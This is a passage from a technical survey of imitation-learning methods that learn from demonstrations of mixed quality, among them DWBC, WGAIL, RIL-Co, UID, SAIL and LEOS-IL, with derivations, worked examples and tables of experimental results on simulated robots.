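The method assumes that every action on one robot has a counterpart on the other that leads to a corresponding state. Because it makes the two sets of predicted scores look alike, it also assumes that both data sets contain similar proportions of good and bad behaviour. Cao and colleagues tested this second assumption on Reacher by changing the source demonstrations from mostly optimal to mostly random while keeping the target data fixed, and the return fell only from −36.7 to −39.5. A similar shift towards worse source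 data on Ant lowered the return from 1,525 to 1,346, so the method tolerated the mismatch fairly well.

### Sorting a large data set with a small clean one

A person can supply a few demonstrations known to be good instead of scores or rankings. The learner then has to find similar behaviour in a larger set of unknown quality.

An obvious approach is to train a classifier with the clean set labelled 1 and the mixed set labelled 0. But the mixed set contains some expert pairs, and the classifier would learn to reject them. Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for this. If a fraction η of the mixed set comes from the expert, the non-expert's contribution to the loss is the loss over the whole mixed set minus η times the loss over the clean set. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning*, use this objective for a discriminator d:

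min over d of η E_clean[−log d] + E_mixed[−log(1 − d)] − η E_clean[−log(1 − d)]

It comes from discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), a method by Xu, Zhan and colleagues. For each pair x, the best output is d(x) = η p_E(x)/p(x), which is the confidence score. With enough data and the right η, a clean set therefore gives the learner the same information as a judge who scores every pair.

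DWBC trains a policy by behavioural cloning, with a discriminator that separates good data from bad, whereas GAIL's separates data from the policy's behaviour. The discriminator also takes as input log π(a|s), the log probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. A policy that has learned something from the expert gives expert-like actions a higher probability, which helps the discriminator to recognise them. The discriminator's outputs in turn weight the policy's loss. In the version that Zhang and colleagues derive for data from a learned simulator, a generated pair has the weight 1/(1 − d), where d is the discriminator's output. An output of 0.9 gives a weight of 10 and an output near 0 gives a weight of about 1, so bad pairs have less influence but still count.

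*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) uses two discriminators in sequence. The first uses positive-unlabelled learning to find "safe" negatives, the samples in the mixed set that look least like the clean ones. The second learns to separate the clean samples from these negatives, without further correction. Its reported results aren't sensitive to the assumed value of η, which is useful because developers rarely know the true value.

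A discriminator trained on a small clean set is likely to overfit, and one that has memorised the set would reject good demonstrations that are not in it. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) notes that discriminator-based methods overfit easily, and it generates additional training data for DWBC partly for that reason.

Even a perfect discriminator can undervalue good behaviour, since a skilful recovery from a slip scores 0 if the expert never slips. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues for this reason that weighting by the expert's distribution wastes many high-quality demonstrations. It proposes weighting each action by its estimated advantage, or how much better it is than what the current policy would do. That would keep the recovery, but it requires the learner to estimate the value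 of actions, which is harder than recognising the expert.

If the learner can practise in the environment, the mixed set may not be worth sorting. In tests by Pan and colleagues, GAIL learned reasonably well from 3,000 expert pairs alone, so a developer with a clean set of that size could train on it alone. Sorting makes more sense when the clean set is very small, or when practice is too dangerous or expensive and the learner has to rely on cloning, which needs examples from many more states.

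### What mistakes by the judges do

Wu and colleagues argue that scoring is cheaper than demonstrating, since a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it. Scores are also the most detailed kind of judgement, because they can mark a single bad moment in a good recording. The effect of a mistake depends on its pattern. At the junction with true scores of 0.9 for left and 0.4 for right, 2IWIL's formula gives these results:

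| Judge's error | Right turns in the learned policy |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Halves every score | 10% |
| Adds 0.1 to every score | 11% |
| Gives right turns 0.8 | 18% |
| Mistakes the novice for the expert | 60% |

If a judge scores everything too low by the same factor, no harm is done, because dividing by the average score cancels the factor. If the judge overrates one kind of mistake, that mistake returns to the policy, however much data there is. If the judge mistakes each driver for the other, the learner ends up with exactly the novice's policy.

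Random errors in scores mostly average out, except near the ends of the scale. Liu and colleagues tested PN-GAIL on Pendulum by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the scores and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. After clipping, noise can only raise a true score of 0, so pairs with that score receive 0.16 on average. PN-GAIL still performed satisfactorily, but in a data set of mostly bad pairs, such errors would give the bad pairs a lot of combined weight.

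A ranking requires less precision than a score, and differences in strictness between judges don't matter as long as each comparison comes from one person. However, a ranking of whole trajectories doesn't show which moments made one better than another. Mistakes also matter more when there are fewer comparisons. Ten ranked trajectories give 45 comparisons, and swapping two neighbours in the order makes only one comparison wrong. Two trajectories give a single comparison, so a mistake reverses all the information the learner has about quality. CAIL's experiments used rankings based on true returns, so they don't show how well it works when judges disagree or make mistakes.

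With a clean set, the person only has to choose demonstrations, but each choice directly affects the result because the learner treats them as the definition of good behaviour. If the novice supplied 10% of the supposedly clean pairs at the junction, even a perfect sorting method would produce a policy that turns right 15% of the time instead of 10%. Setting η too low does less damage than setting it too high, because it scales every ideal output down by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. If η is too high, the estimated non-expert share of some pairs becomes negative. The discriminator can then keep lowering its loss by pushing its output for those pairs towards 1, and it no longer distinguishes pairs that are probably the expert's from pairs that certainly are.

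## Judging demonstrations without quality labels

By the label-swap argument, a learner with only mixed demonstrations cannot tell the expert from the novice better than chance. Scores, rankings and clean examples provide the missing information. Several methods still learn from ungraded mixed demonstrations, and some do well in tests. In place of grades, they assume, for example, that most of the data is good, or that an untrained policy behaves more like a novice than an expert. If the assumption is wrong, the method may favour the novice.

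### WGAIL: weights from the discriminator

WGAIL, or weighted GAIL, gives each demonstrated pair a weight, as 2IWIL does. Wang and colleagues calculate the weights from the two networks that GAIL already trains:

w(s, a) = [ D(s, a)/(1 − D(s, a)) · π_θ(a|s) ]^(1/(β+1))

Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability the learner's policy gives to the recorded action. The setting β is positive, and a larger value makes the weights more equal.

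The researchers wanted the weight to grow with an action's advantage, which is the extra return it brings over the demonstrators' usual behaviour in the same state. They prove that demonstrations weighted by exp(advantage/β) represent a better policy than the unweighted ones. The learner can't compute the advantage without the hidden reward, so they replace it with log π(a|s), where π is the demonstrators' combined policy. Fu and colleagues had shown that the function AIRL learns takes this form at its optimum. The replacement is reasonable for a single demonstrator who chooses better actions more often, but in a mixture of demonstrators it treats common actions as good ones.

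The effect is easiest to see with an ideal discriminator. If the learner visits the same states as the demonstrators, D/(1 − D) equals wπ/π_θ. Multiplying by π_θ leaves wπ, so the learner's policy cancels out, and solving for w gives

w(s, a) = π(a|s)^(1/β)

The weight therefore depends only on how often the demonstrators took that action in that state. This makes the method circular, because the discriminator learned what a demonstration looks like from the whole data set, mistakes included, and WGAIL then uses it to judge the same data. With β = 1, the weights have these effects in a task with one state:

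| Demonstrations | Weight of the good action | Weight of each mistake | Good actions after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% good, 40% the same mistake | 0.6 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 40% good, 60% the same mistake | 0.4 | 0.6 | 31% |
| 40% good, six different mistakes at 10% each | 0.4 | 0.1 | 73% |

In the middle row, WGAIL does worse than plain GAIL, which would choose the good action 40% of the time. The bottom row has just as many mistakes, but they are scattered, so WGAIL improves on the data. Wang and colleagues expect real data to look like the bottom row, because good demonstrations tend to cluster and mistakes tend to differ from one another.

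The formula also compares only actions taken in the same state, so if only the novice ever drives on the verge, the novice's usual action there gets a weight close to 1.

Errors in a real discriminator's outputs carry over into the weights. WGAIL gives every pair a weight of 1 during a warm-up, then estimates the weights early in training, while the discriminator can still easily tell the policy's actions from the demonstrated ones. The policy might then give each recorded action a probability of only 0.001. For actions that make up 60% and 40% of the data, an ideal discriminator would output 0.9983 and 0.9975. If the real one output 0.999 for both, WGAIL would give them equal weights.

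In tests on four simulated robots, an optimal policy supplied half the data and a weaker one the other half. Wang and colleagues measured how far each robot travelled:

| Robot | GAIL | WGAIL | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 114 | 182 | 178 |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 190 | 196 |
| Walker2d | 10.8 | 18.1 | 24.7 |
| Hopper | 11.8 | 14.5 | 18.6 |

WGAIL's lead shrank on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper when both sources were suboptimal, and on Walker2d it fell behind GAIL.

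In another test, three policies each supplied a third of the data. WGAIL ranked them correctly on Ant even though most of the data didn't come from the best policy. The average weights were 0.007 for the worst policy, 0.141 for the middle one and 0.587 for the best. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning usually makes a policy less random as it improves, so the best policy's actions cluster most tightly. If so, WGAIL was detecting consistency, and a person who makes the same mistake every time would also get high weights.

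WGAIL beat GAIL on Ant when the optimal policy supplied 25% to 75% of the demonstration data, but both methods failed at 12.5%. WGAIL also made little difference on most of the five Atari games tested. On Pong, WGAIL scored −6.0 and GAIL scored −6.7, while 2IWIL, which had confidence scores, reached 9.9.

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* tests a version of WGAIL that uses only states. The learner had to move a point to a goal, but some demonstrations exceeded its speed limit. When half the demonstrations were too fast, WGAIL succeeded 20% of the time and the unweighted method 15%. When three of the five demonstrated paths were too fast, WGAIL again succeeded 20% of the time, but the unweighted method succeeded 50% of the time.

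The proposed method trains an auto-encoder on the learner's experience and gives more weight to demonstrated movements that the auto-encoder reconstructs well. It succeeded 90% and 100% of the time. This weighting favors movements the learner can perform, whether or not they are good, so it would not filter out a novice's mistakes that the learner can also make.

### RIL-Co: two classifiers that label data for each other

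RIL-Co, Tangkaratt and colleagues' method from 2020, compares the demonstrations with a second set of pairs that should contain less expert behaviour. This set combines novice pairs with the learner's own:

q(x) = λ p_N(x) + (1 − λ) p_θ(x)

They assume that the learner's behaviour is itself a mixture, with a share κ of expert behaviour and 1 − κ of novice behaviour. Subtracting q from the demonstrations' distribution p then gives

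p(x) − q(x) = [α − κ(1 − λ)] · [p_E(x) − p_N(x)]

If the first factor is positive, a pair is more common in p than in q exactly when it is more common under the expert than under the novice. A classifier that learns to separate p from q therefore also separates the expert from the novice.

Tangkaratt and colleagues prove a matching lemma for the classifier's training loss. Let g(x) be the classifier's output, with positive values meaning "expert". Its balanced risk is

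R(g; p, q) = ½ E_{x∼p}[ℓ(g(x))] + ½ E_{x∼q}[ℓ(−g(x))]

The loss ℓ must be symmetric, which means that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same for every z. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). The lemma is then

R(g; p, q) = [α − κ(1 − λ)] · R(g; p_E, p_N) + constant

Symmetry matters because the same novice pair can appear in both p and q. Together, the two appearances add ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) to the risk. With a symmetric loss this sum is constant, so the pair has no effect on the classifier. With GAIL's logistic loss the sum is smallest at g = 0, so shared pairs push the classifier's output towards 0, where it favours neither p nor q.

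### Why RIL-Co needs an expert majority

Tangkaratt and colleagues set λ to 0.5. The factor in the lemma then depends on the expert share α and on how expert-like the learner has become:

| Learner's expert share, κ | Factor when α = 0.6 | Factor when α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With α = 0.4, the factor reaches zero at κ = 0.8 and then turns negative. Past that point, the comparison set contains more expert behaviour than the demonstrations do, so the classifier's labels reverse and the policy gets more reward for acting like the novice. If α is above 0.5, the factor stays positive throughout training. The researchers chose the smallest λ that guarantees this.

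By itself, the reversal would only push the learner back below κ = 0.8, where the labels become correct again. The learner might then hover around 80% expert behaviour, which is still better than the 40% where GAIL would settle.

Demonstrations with less expert than novice data cause more trouble at the start of training, when an untrained robot may behave like neither demonstrator. If it produces none of the novice's pairs, their density is (1 − α) p_N in the demonstrations and λ p_N in the comparison set. The classifier rejects them only if λ is greater than 1 − α. With α = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, it classifies them as expert behaviour.

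The learner also has no labelled novice pairs for the comparison set, so RIL-Co has to guess which pairs they are. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a classifier on each. In every round:

1. The policy collects 640 new pairs.
2. Each classifier scores 640 demonstrations from its own half and passes up to 128 of those it rejects most confidently to the other classifier.
3. Each classifier trains with its own half as positive examples, and with the pairs it received and the policy's pairs as negative ones.
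4. The policy trains with ℓ(−g) from one of the classifiers as its reward.

A single classifier trained on its own labels would become more confident in its errors. Two classifiers with different data are less likely to share an error, but if both swap the expert and novice labels, each will pass expert pairs to the other as novice pairs. On the 40/60 data, this swapped labelling is consistent throughout training, because the novice, labelled as the expert, supplied 60% of the pairs. Raising λ above 0.6 would keep the factor for the correct labelling positive too, but the swapped labelling would remain just as consistent.

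RIL-Co's symmetric loss and its exchange of labels between classifiers both seem to matter. Performance fell when Tangkaratt and colleagues replaced the symmetric loss with the logistic loss, or let one classifier label its own data. GAIL with the symmetric loss but no exchanged labels was also less robust. With perfect demonstrations, however, GAIL tended to beat RIL-Co, perhaps because every demonstration RIL-Co rejects is then a good one. The researchers suggest starting with λ = 0 and raising it gradually to 0.5.

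RIL-Co doesn't depend on one kind of mistake. When Gaussian noise produced the bad pairs on Ant, RIL-Co eventually matched VILD, which assumes such noise. A more serious limit is how much of the data must come from the expert. RIL-Co did well in the original paper's noise-rate experiment, where the expert supplied most of the data, but poorly in most of Pan and colleagues' tests, where the expert supplied half or a tenth.

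The size of the data set may also affect how methods compare. The experiments in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) used small sets of demonstrations, of which 25% to 75% were optimal. In these experiments, CAIL, which needs a ranking, did not beat RIL-Co or 2IWIL on any task.

### UID: discounting what the policy already does

UID, a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues, uses the learner's progress to decide which demonstrations to emphasize. It assumes that a fraction m of the data resembles the current policy and that the rest is worth imitating. If an untrained policy behaves more like a novice than an expert, discounting the demonstrations that resemble it leaves mostly expert ones.

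UID does this by changing the discriminator's objective:

max over D of min{0, E_{x∼p}[log D] − m E_{x∼p_θ}[log D]} + m E_{x∼p_θ}[log(1 − D)]

The subtraction removes the policy-like part of the data from the positive examples. The minimum limits the result to zero, so the discriminator cannot exploit a subtraction that removes too much.

As long as m p_θ is never greater than p, the ideal discriminator is 1 − m p_θ/p, and the policy's reward is

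−log(1 − D*) = log(p/p_θ) − log m

If the expert and the novice each supplied half the data, and the policy has learned to copy the novice exactly, GAIL would still give it a reward of about 0.41 per step. With m = 0.5, UID gives no reward for the novice's behaviour and a large reward for the expert's, so the policy has a stronger incentive to stop copying the novice.

That incentive doesn't last, because Wang and colleagues prove that UID's objective, like GAIL's, reaches its optimum only when the policy matches the entire data set. UID can also push a good policy back towards the mistakes harder than GAIL does. For example, when 60% of the actions in the data are good and the policy already acts well 80% of the time, UID with m = 0.7 gives a reward of 0.07 for the good action and 1.05 for the mistake, while GAIL gives 0.56 and 1.10.

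Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the policy imitating the best demonstrations first and gradually taking in the others, as in self-paced learning. This fits their measurements, in which the accuracy of UID's discriminator on the optimal demonstrations fell during training. If they are right, the final return depends on when training stops, and a long enough run should lose some of the gain.

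UID could also beat GAIL without favouring the expert. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GAIL scored well below the average of its data, so a method that only matched the data would have looked like a large improvement. UID's reward might help it match the data. The reward has the same log ratio as AIRL's but, with m below 1, is still positive when the policy matches the data. Training far beyond the usual stopping point and testing UID on perfect demonstrations would help to separate these explanations.

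### UID's results

As the share of optimal demonstrations on Ant fell from 50% to 16.7%, UID's return stayed clearly above GAIL's. WGAIL had the highest return at 50%, but it dropped quickly and was about the same as GAIL's below 25%. Setting m to 0.7 gave the best results in most cases, though other values also worked fairly well.

In the main comparison, an optimal policy and three worse ones supplied equal amounts of data, so the optimal share was 25%. The worse policies were either copies saved during training or the optimal policy with Gaussian noise added to its actions. Wang and colleagues applied UID both to GAIL and to a Wasserstein version of it:

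| Source of bad data and robot | GAIL | GAIL with UID | Wasserstein | Wasserstein with UID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved policies, Ant | 1,348 | 1,709 | 1,179 | 1,674 |
| Saved policies, HalfCheetah | 2,282 | 2,569 | 2,159 | 3,276 |
| Saved policies, Walker2d | 2,180 | 2,359 | 1,873 | 2,482 |
| Gaussian noise, Ant | 2,039 | 2,490 | 1,797 | 2,426 |
| Gaussian noise, HalfCheetah | 3,124 | 3,582 | 2,758 | 3,983 |
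| Gaussian noise, Walker2d | 2,656 | 3,364 | 2,786 | 3,343 |

UID raised the return in all 12 comparisons, by 8% to 27% over GAIL and by 20% to 52% over the Wasserstein version. Two of the six gains over GAIL could be due to chance (p = 0.07 for Ant with saved policies and 0.16 for Walker2d with noise). A method that used confidence scores did better than UID on Ant with saved policies, reaching 1,974, so UID did not always make up for the missing labels.

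The researchers also tested UID on ten recordings of people remotely controlling a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. They considered three of the recordings optimal. UID did better than the four methods they compared it with. One task with ten recordings is limited evidence, but it is useful because Orsini and colleagues warn that methods tested only on artificial demonstrations may perform poorly with human ones. The main tests of WGAIL, RIL-Co and LEOS-IL used only artificial demonstrations.

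### SAIL: selecting demonstrations during training

SAIL, an earlier method from the same group, makes the order of learning explicit. *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) builds it on Wasserstein GAIL, whose critic gives each state-action pair a score r(x) that also serves as the policy's reward. SAIL keeps a demonstration only if its score reaches a threshold K. A softer version keeps every demonstration and weights it by 1/(1 + e^(K − r)).

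SAIL trains on all the demonstrations for roughly the first 10% of the run. It then applies a threshold that starts at the median score, which keeps half of the demonstrations, and gradually falls until nearly all of them are included again. SAIL therefore also ends with almost the same target as the method it modifies.

The researchers ordered six saved policies from worst to best. One data set came from the four worst, and the other from the two worst and the two best:

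| Data and robot | GAIL | Wasserstein GAIL | SAIL, soft weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four worst, Ant | 36 | 1,210 | 1,729 |
| Four worst, HalfCheetah | 326 | 462 | 4,035 |
| Two worst and two best, Ant | 2,610 | 2,638 | 3,289 |
| Two worst and two best, HalfCheetah | 3,747 | 3,437 | 4,415 |

Part of SAIL's success may come from preventing training failures. On HalfCheetah, without the two best policies' data, SAIL scored almost as high as it did with that data, while the other two methods' scores nearly collapsed. Wang and colleagues attribute GAIL's low scores on the worse data to unstable training.

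SAIL has some of WGAIL's circularity, because its critic selects the data it is trained on. A rejected demonstration no longer raises the critic's score for similar behaviour, so an early mistake can persist until the threshold falls. If the expert supplied less than half the data, even a perfect critic would accept some bad pairs at the start.

### LEOS-IL: learning from who did what

LEOS-IL, Pan and colleagues' method, requires labels for which demonstrator recorded each pair, but not for how skilled each demonstrator is. It assumes that the demonstrators all mix the same two behaviours in different proportions. If so, any pair that is more typical of some demonstrators than others provides some information about skill.

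Its first stage trains a scoring model, f(x), which estimates how likely x would be to come from the expert if the expert and the novice had supplied equal amounts of data. Nobody has labelled any pairs, so the model learns by predicting who recorded them. When everyone supplied the same amount of data, the probability that demonstrator i recorded x is proportional to

α_i f(x) + (1 − α_i)(1 − f(x))

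In the earlier example, Anna turned left 70% of the time and Ben 10%. If their expert shares are 0.7 and 0.1, and f is 1 for left turns and 0 for right turns, the formula attributes 87.5% of left turns and 25% of right turns to Anna. Those are the true proportions, so changing f would not reduce the training loss.

The shares are unknown, so LEOS-IL starts with random values between 0.1 and 0.9. It then alternates between training f with the current shares and setting each demonstrator's share to the fraction of their pairs that f scores above 0.5.

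Counting pairs this way works well only if the expert and the novice rarely do the same thing. Suppose the expert turns left 90% of the time and the novice 40%. A demonstrator with an expert share of 10% then turns left 45% of the time. The correct f for a left turn is 0.69, so LEOS-IL would count all those turns as expert and estimate the expert share at 45%.

Some random starts fail to tell the demonstrators apart and end with nearly identical estimates for all of them. LEOS-IL starts again if the variance of the estimates is below 0.0005, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The rule works only if the demonstrators' skills differ by at least that much. If the true shares were closer together, LEOS-IL would reject even a correct answer and keep restarting.

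Because f can score worse demonstrations higher than better ones, an expert checks five pairs to decide whether to flip the scores. On Ant, one check worked nearly as well as five, with a return of 5,434 against 6,085 when expert shares ranged widely, and 5,810 against 5,932 when they were all low. A single check is riskier when the scores are less accurate. On Walker2d with low shares, 14% of the labels were wrong after the first stage, so one random check would give the wrong answer that often, while a majority of five would do so only about 2% of the time.

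### Refining the scores while the policy learns

In the second stage, the policy trains on the reward −log(1 − f(x)) while LEOS-IL continues to update f. The scoring model f is still trained to predict who recorded each demonstration, but now also to give low scores to the learner's own behaviour, much like GAIL's discriminator. A third loss term trains f to give intermediate scores to blends of presumed expert pairs and the learner's pairs, which makes f change more smoothly.

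The presumed expert pairs are the highest-scoring fraction k of the demonstrations. LEOS-IL selects them again every round until the selection has barely changed for five rounds in a row, then fixes it. Otherwise, once the learner became skilled, its behaviour would train f to give low scores to good actions.

When expert shares ranged from 10% to 90%, the first stage needed only one start and classified more than 99.9% of the pairs correctly. It had more difficulty when all the shares were between 5% and 15%. Precision here means the percentage of presumed expert pairs that really came from the expert:

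| Robot | Average number of starts | Estimated average share (true value 10%) | Precision before refinement | Precision after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.8 | 20% | 52% | 98% |
| HalfCheetah | 9.8 | 14% | 74% | 99.9% |
| Swimmer | 3.6 | 13% | 79% | 88% |
| Walker2d | 2.8 | 23% | 43% | 92% |

The increase in precision overstates how much the scores improved, because Pan and colleagues changed the selection rule between the two measurements. Before refinement, they selected every pair scoring above 0.5, which on Ant meant about 5,900 pairs. Afterwards, they selected only the top 10%, or 3,000 pairs, which matched the true number of expert pairs. Selecting fewer pairs would have raised precision even with the old scores, if those scores tended to rank expert pairs above the others.

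That 10% came from outside the method, since Pan and colleagues set k to the true average expert share in each test. Their experiments on Ant show how much this matters:

| Fraction selected, k | Return when the true share is 10% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5,888 |
| 10% | 5,932 |
| 15% | 3,663 |
| 20% | 1,757 |

LEOS-IL estimated the average share at about 20%. Using that estimate would have given a return of around 1,757, not much better than the 1,440 that plain GAIL got from the same data. Choosing too small a fraction did little harm, so a low guess is safer than the method's estimate.

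Other parts of the second stage also mattered when the shares were low. Without reselection, the return on Ant fell from 5,932 to 3,316, and without the rule that eventually fixes the selection, it fell to 1,018. The definition of f assumes equal amounts of expert and novice data, and changing the assumed expert share from 50% to 60% reduced the return to 2,928.

The number of demonstrators mattered much less. With two demonstrators whose expert shares were 5% and 15%, LEOS-IL still earned 6,051. Giving it the true shares or labels helped only marginally, so on these data the demonstrators' identities were almost as useful as labels.

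Real demonstrators differ in more than skill, but LEOS-IL has only one score per pair to capture all their differences. If Ben drives only at night, darkness helps identify him, and f may give every night-time pair a low score, however good the driving was. An expert who checks five pairs can have all the scores flipped, but that won't help if the scores measure the time of day.
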